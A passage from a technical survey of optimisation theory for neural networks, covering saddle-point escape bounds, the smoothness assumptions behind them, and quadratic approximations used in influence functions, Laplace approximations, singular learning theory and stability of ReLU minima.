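3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount, return the weights from before the random move.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a lower bound f_min, a Lipschitz gradient and a Lipschitz Hessian. With high probability, the algorithm returns an ε-second-order stationary point after a number of steps of order

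L(f(θ₀) − f_min)/ε²,

times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains the number of parameters d. Gradient descent has the same bound for finding a small gradient, without the logarithmic factor. An earlier noisy method needed at least d⁴ steps.

L-smoothness handles the steps with a large gradient. By the descent lemma, each one lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖².

The Lipschitz Hessian handles the saddles. Take two runs that start slightly apart along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, −γ. Their difference v changes according to

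vₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH − ηΔₜ)vₜ,

where H is the Hessian at the point where the algorithm added noise, and Δₜ is the difference between H and the average Hessian on the segment joining the runs. The size of Δₜ is at most ρ times the sum of a few distances, all of which are small while both runs stay nearby. The separation then grows by a factor of at least 1 + ηγ/2 per step, so the runs cannot both stay. The proof shows that at least one of them lowers the loss substantially.

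The starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck therefore form a thin layer, which Jin and colleagues compare to a pancake. The noise is unlikely to move the iterate into this layer.

Symmetry lets the proof split each displacement into perpendicular parts along the eigenvectors of H. Without the Δₜ term, these parts would evolve independently. With an asymmetric matrix, one part could affect another, as in the earlier example where the first step made the distance five times larger even though all the eigenvalues were safe.

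At the saddle of the two-weight loss, a small displacement along the diagonal grows by about 10% per step when η = 0.1. If the noise puts the weights ten times closer to the line a = −b, escape takes only about 24 more steps. This is why the bound grows with a logarithm.

### Cubic regularisation and third-order smoothness

Cubic regularisation, which Nesterov and Polyak introduced in 2006, uses the Hessian directly. Each step chooses the δ that minimises

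∇f(θ)·δ + ½δᵀ∇²f(θ)δ + (ρ/6)‖δ‖³.

If the Hessian is Lipschitz, this expression is an upper bound on the change in the loss. It is zero at δ = 0, so the δ that minimizes it never raises the loss. This step of the argument doesn't require a bound on the Hessian itself. The method takes on the order of ε^(−3/2) steps, but each step uses the full Hessian, which is usually impractical for a large network.

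At a saddle with lowest eigenvalue −γ, the cubic step has length 2γ/ρ and lowers the loss by at least 2γ³/(3ρ²). Yu and colleagues improve on this kind of step by assuming that the third derivative is Lipschitz, with constant L₃. As the first section explained, taking two opposite steps along the direction of negative curvature leaves only the fourth-order error to limit their length. If each step has length s, the average change in the loss is at most

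−½γs² + (L₃/24)s⁴.

The best choice is s = √(6γ/L₃), which guarantees an average drop of 3γ²/(2L₃). For small γ, this is much larger than a drop proportional to γ³.

The table compares the two steps from the saddle of the two-weight loss, where γ = 1. The value of ρ holds in the disc of radius √2, which just reaches the minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Assumption | Step length | Guaranteed drop | Actual drop |
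|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz Hessian, ρ = 4.24 | 0.47 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Lipschitz third derivative, L₃ = 3 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second step lands exactly on a minimum. This example is unusually favourable because along the diagonal the loss is a fourth-degree polynomial that matches the bound exactly.

In the stochastic setting, the algorithm cannot compare the two losses exactly. Yu and colleagues therefore choose the direction at random, which gives the same average drop. Between escapes, they use an existing method that reduces the noise in the gradients. The total cost depends on which derivatives are Lipschitz:

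| Method | Lipschitz derivatives | Cost, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | first and second | ε^(−2) full gradients |
| Cubic regularisation | second | ε^(−3/2) steps with a full Hessian |
| Best earlier stochastic methods | first and second | ε^(−7/2) stochastic gradients |
| Yu and colleagues | first, second and third | ε^(−10/3) stochastic gradients |

The improvement in the last row is a factor of ε^(−1/6), which is 10 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Yu and colleagues assume that each random sample's loss has a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, and add the condition that the average loss has a Lipschitz third derivative. The two-weight loss meets only this added condition globally.

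### Which premises hold for networks

In their abstract, Jin and colleagues list deep learning among the theorem's direct applications. But Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar say that networks almost never have a Lipschitz gradient in their parameters.

Deeper networks can also have non-strict saddles. With three weights, the loss becomes (abc − 1)²/2. Its gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin, so the origin is an exact second-order stationary point with a loss of 0.5. Nearby points also pass the approximate test. At a = b = c = 0.05, the loss is 0.4999, the gradient has length 0.0043 and the lowest eigenvalue is −0.1. The third derivative near the origin makes ρ at least 1.15, so with ε = 0.01 the test allows eigenvalues down to about −0.107. Perturbed gradient descent could therefore stop at this point without contradicting its theorem.

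The noise also differs from practice. Jin and colleagues draw it equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues point out that noise from sampling examples often varies too little in some directions, so the theorem does not automatically apply to ordinary mini-batch training.

ReLU kinks cause a more basic problem. *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that second-order stationary points are meaningful only if the Hessian is continuous. In the one-neuron example, a point just on the inactive side of the boundary has zero gradient and zero Hessian, so it counts as second-order stationary for every ε. If the Hessian were ρ-Lipschitz, the loss could fall by at most ρr³/6 within a distance r of such a point. In the example, the loss starts to fall at a rate of √2 as soon as the weights cross the boundary.

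### Constants only where training goes

If training stays in a bounded region, the constants only need to hold there. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) uses this idea in the avoidance theorem, bounding the Hessian over a region that gradient descent never leaves.

For the two-weight loss, such a region is easy to find. Start at (3, 1), where the loss is 2. While the loss does not rise, ab stays between −1 and 3. Small steps also never increase the size of a² − b², which starts at 8. Since

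(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b²,

a² + b² never exceeds 10. In that disc, L is 16 and ρ is about 9.5, so the original avoidance proof works for any step size below 1/16. Perturbed gradient descent needs a slightly larger disc to allow for the noise.

Jin and colleagues do the same for matrix factorisation, which minimises ½‖UUᵀ − M‖² over matrices U. In the region ‖U‖² < Γ, the loss has L = 8Γ and ρ = 12√Γ, and they prove that neither the steps nor the noise takes U out of this region. Starting from U = 0, their bound on the number of steps grows as the fourth power of M's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. They suspect that this dependence comes from using a single worst-case ρ for the whole region.

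Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity*, replace the fixed constants with increasing functions of the loss, one bounding the size of the Hessian and another bounding the third derivative. They choose the step size from the initial loss. Each step, or each block of steps when there is noise, then lowers the loss with high probability, so the same bounds keep applying. Perturbed gradient descent still needs about ε^(−2) gradients, and a version of stochastic gradient descent with restarts needs about ε^(−7/2). The guarantee on the lowest eigenvalue becomes −√ε, without ρ.

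Their worked examples are phase retrieval, which recovers a vector from squared measurements, and principal component analysis. The two-weight loss violates both their condition and the earlier one based on excess loss. Adding the same penalty, (λ/2)(a² + b²), makes it satisfy their condition. The third derivative is then at most 3√(2f/λ), which is 600 for λ = 0.0001 and a loss of 2.

A smooth activation and error function are enough for the avoidance theorem of Musat and Boumal, whatever the size of the weights. Perturbed gradient descent, cubic regularisation and the method of Yu and colleagues also need a bounded region, or limits like those of Cao and colleagues. None of these conditions makes ρ finite for a ReLU network whose gradient jumps at a boundary inside the region.

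### Saddles on a kink

For losses with kinks, proofs need a different definition of a strict saddle. The function |x| − y², for example, has no Hessian at the origin, but it curves downwards along the line x = 0. Musat and Boumal report that it is too weak to define a strict saddle as a critical point where the loss falls quadratically in some direction. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2021) describe functions with a continuous gradient on which gradient descent converges to such points from a set of starting points with positive volume. They therefore redefine strict saddles in their avoidance results for nonsmooth losses.

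### The cost of smoothing a ReLU

Tsikouras and colleagues avoid the kinks by replacing the ReLU with softplus. Their main lemma shows what a second-order stationary point can reveal about a network. In one dimension, the objective is

f(w, b) = E[g(wx + b)] + λw²,

where x is standard normal and g stands for the rest of the network and the error function. Integration by parts turns E[x g′(wx + b)] into wE[g″(wx + b)], and that last average is the second derivative of f in b. So

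∂f/∂w = w(∂²f/∂b² + 2λ).

At an ε-second-order stationary point, the left side is at most ε in size and ∂²f/∂b² is at least −√(ρε). If 2λ > √(ρε), it follows that

|w| ≤ ε/(2λ − √(ρε)).

In a network with normally distributed inputs, the same argument applies to first-layer weights along input directions that do not affect the labels. With a small enough ε, those weights are close to zero.

The values of L and ρ in the table come from the earlier bounds on the second and third derivatives of softplus with steepness k, and they leave out any contribution from the rest of the network. The last column shows how the bound for perturbed gradient descent grows with k when the eigenvalue guarantee is fixed at its k = 1 value.

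| Steepness k | ρ | Lowest eigenvalue allowed at ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ must exceed | Relative steps for a fixed eigenvalue guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | −0.00031 | 0.00016 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | −0.0031 | 0.0016 | 10⁵ |
| 100 | 962 | −0.031 | 0.016 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 96,225 | −0.31 | 0.16 | 10¹⁵ |

Multiplying the steepness k by 100 multiplies ρ by 10,000 and makes the eigenvalue guarantee 100 times weaker. Restoring the guarantee requires making ε 10,000 times smaller. The bound on the number of steps contains L/ε², and L is also 100 times larger, so the bound grows by a factor of 10¹⁰. If ε and λ stay fixed while k increases and the activation approaches the ReLU, the lemma eventually stops applying.

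This is a worst case over inputs. If a unit's input varies with standard deviation σ, the third derivative of its average output with respect to its bias is at most about 0.24/σ², however large k is. Steep softplus units could therefore behave much better than the table suggests, as long as their inputs stay spread out. This effect disappears as σ approaches zero, and Tsikouras and colleagues do not use it.

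Their proof for general networks has a separate gap. It relies on the claim that composing two functions with Lipschitz gradients and Hessians gives another such function. The output ab and the error ½(u − 1)² both have these properties, but their composition, the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², has neither. The argument therefore needs bounded weights as well as a smooth activation.

In the experiment, a softplus network with 1,000 hidden units learned from a teacher whose output depended on a single direction in a two-dimensional input. The first-layer weights aligned with that direction, as the lemma predicts. The softplus steepness was only 2, so the experiment did not test the ReLU limit. The penalty λ was 10⁻⁵, and the algorithm added noise when the gradient fell below 10⁻⁶. At that gradient size, the lemma requires ρ to be below 0.0004. The third derivative of the softplus alone reaches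 0.38, although small output weights could make ρ lower for the whole network. The weights may therefore have aligned under conditions the lemma does not cover.

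## Quadratic approximations around a trained network

At a minimum θ* of the training loss the gradient is zero, so the loss nearby depends mainly on the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion:

f(θ* + δ) ≈ f(θ*) + ½δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian at θ*. Researchers use this approximation to estimate, without retraining, how one training example affected a network, how uncertain its weights are, which weights it can do without, and how large a region of low loss surrounds it. Most of these methods need an invertible Hessian, which large networks usually lack. Their accuracy also depends on how fast the Hessian changes away from θ*.

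### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one training example counted for less. Let f be the average loss over N examples and ℓ the loss on one of them. Reducing that example's weight by ε changes the objective to f − εℓ, and ε = 1/N removes the example. At the new minimum θ(ε),

∇f(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating in ε at ε = 0 gives Hθ′ = ∇ℓ. Removing the example therefore moves the weights by about

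(1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*).

The dot product of this vector with the gradient of a test example's loss estimates the change in that loss. The derivation has these premises:

- f and ℓ have continuous second derivatives near θ*.
- The gradient of f is exactly zero at θ*.
- H is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.
- Retraining would reach the minimum that moves continuously away from θ* as ε grows.

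A strongly convex loss guarantees the last two premises because it has only one minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) notes that neural network losses are often not strongly convex. The two-weight loss L(a, b) is an example, since its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum, all of which lie on the curve ab = 1.

The estimate is only first-order in ε, so it can be wrong even for a quadratic loss. Fit a single number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by squared error, and the best value is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, but the formula predicts 2.8. The second-order term shows where such errors come from:

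θ″ = H⁻¹(2∇²ℓ θ′ − ∇³f[θ′, θ′]).

The first part is the removed example's own curvature, which causes the error in the mean, and the second is the change in the Hessian. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) derives higher-order corrections and notes that most derivations treat the third derivative as negligible.

### The Laplace approximation, basin volume and pruning

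In Bayesian statistics, if f is the average negative log-likelihood and the prior is flat, the probability density of the weights is proportional to e^(−Nf). The Laplace approximation replaces f with its quadratic expansion. The weights then follow a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance (NH)⁻¹, and

∫ e^(−Nf(θ)) dθ ≈ e^(−Nf(θ*)) (2π/N)^(d/2) / √(det H).

The approximation becomes exact as N grows if f has continuous second derivatives near θ*, H is positive definite, the integral is finite, and the loss outside any neighbourhood of θ* exceeds f(θ*) by at least some fixed positive amount. The last condition rules out a second, equally good minimum.

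The same expansion gives an estimate of a basin's volume. The region where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε is approximately an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H). If any eigenvalue of H is zero, this estimate is infinite.

Pruning by curvature goes back to Optimal Brain Damage (1989). Deleting the weight θᵢ sets it to zero, which raises the loss by a predicted ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ², and the method deletes the weights with the smallest predicted rises. At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight loss, the predicted rise for deleting one weight is 0.5, which is exact because the loss is quadratic in each weight separately. For deleting both, the quadratic approximation with off-diagonal terms included predicts a rise of 2, but the actual rise is 0.5.

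### How far the approximation holds

Along a direction with curvature λ > 0, the quadratic term at distance r from the minimum is λr²/2. If the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ, the error is at most ρr³/6. The ratio of the two is

(ρr³/6) / (λr²/2) = ρr/(3λ).

The error stays below a fraction c of the quadratic term if r is at most 3cλ/ρ, the *trust radius*. *FishBack* (2026) derives the same kind of radius for changes to a transformer's activations. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the cubic error bound to changes in a network's input. It finds that a second-order bound is tighter than a first-order one only up to a certain radius, which also shrinks as ρ grows.

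At (1, 1), the two-weight loss has λ = 2 along the diagonal, and its third derivative along that line stays below about 4.6 for the first 0.13 units. The trust radius for a 10% error is therefore 0.13, and the actual error there is 9.4%. The pruning estimate failed because deleting both weights moves the parameters 1.41 units, far outside this radius.

The next table keeps ρ = 10 and the 10% tolerance, and varies the curvature.

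| Curvature λ | Trust radius | Change in loss at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 450 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00045 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The radius shrinks in proportion to λ, and the change in loss at that radius shrinks in proportion to λ³. In a nearly flat direction, the bound therefore guarantees accuracy only for changes in loss far too small to matter. It is a worst-case bound, so the approximation may hold well beyond this radius if the third derivative is small in that direction.

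Under the Laplace approximation with N examples, the typical distance from the minimum is 1/√(Nλ). Keeping this distance within the trust radius requires about 1,100 examples at λ = 1 and about 1.1 billion at λ = 0.01.

No fixed distance marks where higher-order terms start to dominate for every loss, because that point depends on λ and ρ, and rescaling the weights changes all the distances. The threshold of 1 given in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) therefore does not hold in general.

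Adding more Taylor terms doesn't always improve the approximation. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) gives the example 1/(x + a). This function is smooth for all positive x, but its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < a. With a = 1, the true value at x = 2 is 1/3, while the successive approximations are 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11.

### Zero curvature without flatness

The function w⁴ has a minimum at w = 0, where its second derivative is zero. Its quadratic approximation there is therefore zero everywhere, but the function rises to 0.0625 at w = 0.5 and to 16 at w = 2.

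Influence functions break down here. Suppose the training loss is w⁴ and one example has slope 1 at w = 0. Reducing its weight by ε moves the minimum to the solution of 4w³ = ε, which is w = (ε/4)^(1/3). For small ε this grows faster than any multiple of ε, so the derivative that the formula needs is infinite. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant μ to every eigenvalue of H. With μ = 0.001, the results are:

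| ε | Actual change in w | Damped estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.000004 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The damped estimate is 40 times too large in one case and less than half the true value in the other.

A zero eigenvalue can also come from a path along which the loss is constant. At (1, 1), the two-weight loss has zero curvature in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve ab = 1. The loss stays at zero along that curve, although it rises along the straight line in the same direction, where L(1 + s, 1 − s) = s⁴/2.

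### Why singular learning theory uses analyticity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, measures a basin without inverting the Hessian, using how quickly the volume of the region with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. Up to logarithmic factors, this volume scales as ε^κ, where κ is the *learning coefficient*. For w² the coefficient is ½, because the region has length 2√ε, and for w⁴ it is ¼. For d weights and a positive definite Hessian it is d/2. The two-weight loss on a bounded region containing minima has κ = ½ instead of 1, because the loss rises across the curve ab = 1 but stays constant along it.

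The coefficient κ replaces d/2 in the Laplace approximation. With N examples, −log ∫ e^(−Nf) is roughly Nf(θ*) + κ log N, so among regions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior gives more probability to those with a smaller κ.

Watanabe's proof needs an analytic loss because it relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem that gives new coordinates near any minimum. In these coordinates, the excess loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, times a factor that is never zero. The volume can then be computed with ordinary integrals. Infinite differentiability isn't enough. The function e^(−1/w²), set to 0 at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, all zero at its minimum. The region where it is below ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which is still 0.47 at ε = 10⁻⁸ and shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε.

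ReLU networks don't meet the premise directly. On a finite training set with squared error, the loss is a polynomial on each piece between activation boundaries, and resolution can treat the pieces separately, so a learning coefficient can still exist. The loss averaged over a continuous distribution of inputs is harder to handle. Take one ReLU unit with weight w, bias 1 and a standard normal input x. Its average squared output is w² + 1 minus a contribution from the inputs with wx + 1 < 0. That contribution is positive for every non-zero w, but as w approaches 0 it shrinks faster than any power of w, much like e^(−1/w²). The average is therefore infinitely differentiable at w = 0 but not analytic there. A term this small may rarely change the learning coefficient, but a proof has to account for it.

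#### What the measured coefficient captures

Researchers estimate κ by sampling weights near a trained solution with probability proportional to e^(−βf) and multiplying the average excess loss by β, which plays the role of N. For w⁴ this gives the correct value, ¼. Papers on singular learning theory often interpret the estimate as a geometric property of a singularity, but the blog post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that at realistic data sizes the estimate mostly measures something else.

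The post's example is a network with 128 tanh units, no biases and 256 weights, which learns to output 0 on normally distributed inputs. When all the weights are zero, the Hessian is zero too. The post gives the coefficient in the limit as 64. But the network's possible outputs are combinations of patterns that get smaller very quickly, so with a realistic number of examples only a few patterns measurably affect the loss. In a sampling experiment, the estimate grew roughly with the square of log N. The post estimates that it would reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset.

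The figure of 64 is too high, which weakens that last step. Suppose the inner weights bᵢ are at most t = ε^(1/6) in size and the output weights aᵢ at most 1. Since tanh(u) differs from u by at most |u|³/3, the nonlinear part of the output is of order √ε and adds only order ε to the loss. The linear part is small enough if the sum Σaᵢbᵢ is below about √ε in size. This holds for a fraction of order √ε/t = ε^(1/3) of these weight settings. The low-loss region therefore has a volume of at least order ε^(128/6 + 1/3), so κ is at most about 21.7. Allowing the cubic and higher terms to cancel as well lowers the upper limit to about 5.7. The estimate could therefore level off with far less data than assumed in the post.

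The post's broader point doesn't depend on that number. The loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² has a learning coefficient of ½, but an estimate made where the excess loss is around 10⁻⁴ would give ¼, because the quadratic term is negligible at that scale. A measured coefficient therefore describes the basin at the chosen scale of loss. According to the post, this is a useful measure of basin volume, but it shouldn't be equated with the learning coefficient, which is defined in the limit as excess loss goes to zero.

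### Tests of influence functions on networks

The early results were discouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with retraining for small networks trained on the Iris flower data, where the exact Hessian could be computed. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay but 0.508 without it, when the Hessian was singular and needed damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks.

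Basu and colleagues partly blamed the larger curvature of deep networks for errors in the Taylor approximation. But large curvature alone doesn't cause such errors: for a fixed ρ, it enlarges the trust radius. The comparison also combined several violated premises, which Bae and colleagues later separated into five differences:

- **Starting point:** retraining from new random weights may reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at θ*.
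- **Damping:** it acts like a penalty for moving away from θ*.
- **Incomplete training:** if the gradient at the trained weights isn't zero, retraining also continues the original training.
- **Linearisation:** the formula treats the outputs as linear in the weights and the error function as quadratic.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product with H⁻¹.

Changes in curvature have their effect through linearisation. The first three differences were the largest across tasks from regression to language modelling, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer, incomplete training mattered most.

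Bae and colleagues then defined an objective that removes the first three differences. It lowers the weight of the chosen example while keeping the other predictions close to those of the trained network and penalising movement of the weights. On MNIST, the influence estimates had these correlations with the actual changes in test loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from θ* | New objective |
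|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

This is good evidence that curvature changes weren't the main cause of the earlier failures, but it doesn't show that they would be harmless without damping. Damping shortens the step in flat directions, where the trust radius is smallest, so it also reduces the linearisation error, which rose sharply when the researchers removed more examples at once. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also treats the damped formula as exact for the new objective rather than as an approximation to retraining.

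Random variation between training runs also makes the comparison harder. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that removing one example shifts the distribution of trained networks so little that a few retraining runs can't detect it. They also prove that influence functions can describe this shift without a convex loss. Their first theorem is that when stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to a minimum, the sensitivity of the final weights to an example approaches the influence formula, plus a component in directions where the Hessian is zero.

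In place of convexity, the theorem assumes that the Hessian is bounded and Lipschitz, which fails globally even for the two-weight loss, and that its non-zero eigenvalues at minima are bounded away from zero. It also assumes that the example's gradient has no component in the directions of zero curvature, which excludes the w⁴ case above. A second theorem uses the Laplace approximation and assumes bounded first, second and third derivatives. Late in training in a regression experiment, influence estimates reached a correlation of about 90% with the results of direct differentiation through the training run.

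In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of curvature matrix matters. They trained small tanh networks on 8 × 8 images of digits and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate matrices consistently gave better estimates. The approximation that needs the least computation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and simplifies the matrix within it. Replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the total loss in accuracy between the Hessian and K-FAC after 10 epochs (passes through the data), 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. This is consistent with the Gauss-Newton split, since the omitted model term vanishes as the network fits its data. The experiment used no damping, but it discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. All the matrices describe curvature at a single point,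 so the experiment doesn't measure how curvature changes on the way to the retrained weights.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, reduced the solver error in larger networks. They predicted the outcome of training on random halves of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged over several trained networks. For a convolutional image classifier, averaging gave 0.6, against 0.25 for a common method that needs less computation. Stopping the solver after J iterations with step size α is equivalent to adding damping of about 1/(αJ), which suppresses the flattest directions. Leaving those directions out made the predictions clearly worse, even though the quadratic approximation has its smallest guaranteed range along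 them.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how the losses on training and test examples vary together. When the Hessian is invertible and there is enough data, the result approaches the classical formula.

In the largest controlled test, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2-type language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether three influence methods found those sentences. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they often lacked the chosen pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and model size. The methods also compressed and rescaled the gradients, so these errors can't be attributed to changes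 in curvature.

### Stable minima of one-dimensional ReLU networks

The quadratic approximation also supports theorems about which solutions gradient descent can settle on. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues study networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained with squared error, in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024). Such a network computes a chain of straight lines that meet at *knots*, where a hidden unit switches on or off.

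Under the quadratic approximation, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the sharpness is at most 2/η. This bound provably limits how much the slope of the fitted function can change in total, with less weight on changes near the edges of the data. Larger steps therefore favour simpler functions. With noisy labels, gradient descent can't settle on a solution that fits all n labels exactly unless η is at most of order 1/n².

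With logistic loss, flatness alone gives no such protection. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) construct networks that fit any set of labels with confidence γ and whose sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows. They place the knots slightly away from the training inputs to keep the loss twice differentiable.

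Both papers require twice-differentiable solutions, which excludes functions with a knot exactly on a training input. Minima can occur at the excluded settings for a range of datasets, although Qiao and Wang call the exclusion harmless because the excluded weights have measure zero and a differentiable setting always lies arbitrarily close. For example, when a network c + v·ReLU(wx + b) with all four parameters trainable is fitted to the points (−1, 0.1), (0, −0.2), (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.9), the best fit is ReLU(x), with its knot on the training input 0. Moving the knot a small distance t either way raises half the sum of squared errors by about 0.1t. The best knot stays at 0 when the four target values change slightly.

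A nearby differentiable parameter setting makes almost the same predictions, but it isn't a minimum, and its regular Hessian leaves out the V-shaped valley. As with ½(|w| + 1)², gradient descent with a fixed step size η can't converge to the kink. Its steps usually land on differentiable settings, and Qiao and colleagues also cover any such setting whose sharpness is close to or below 2/η, whether or not it is a minimum. Their bounds can therefore still apply while training moves around the best fit. If the step size shrinks, training can converge to the best fit itself, where the Hessian they use doesn't exist.
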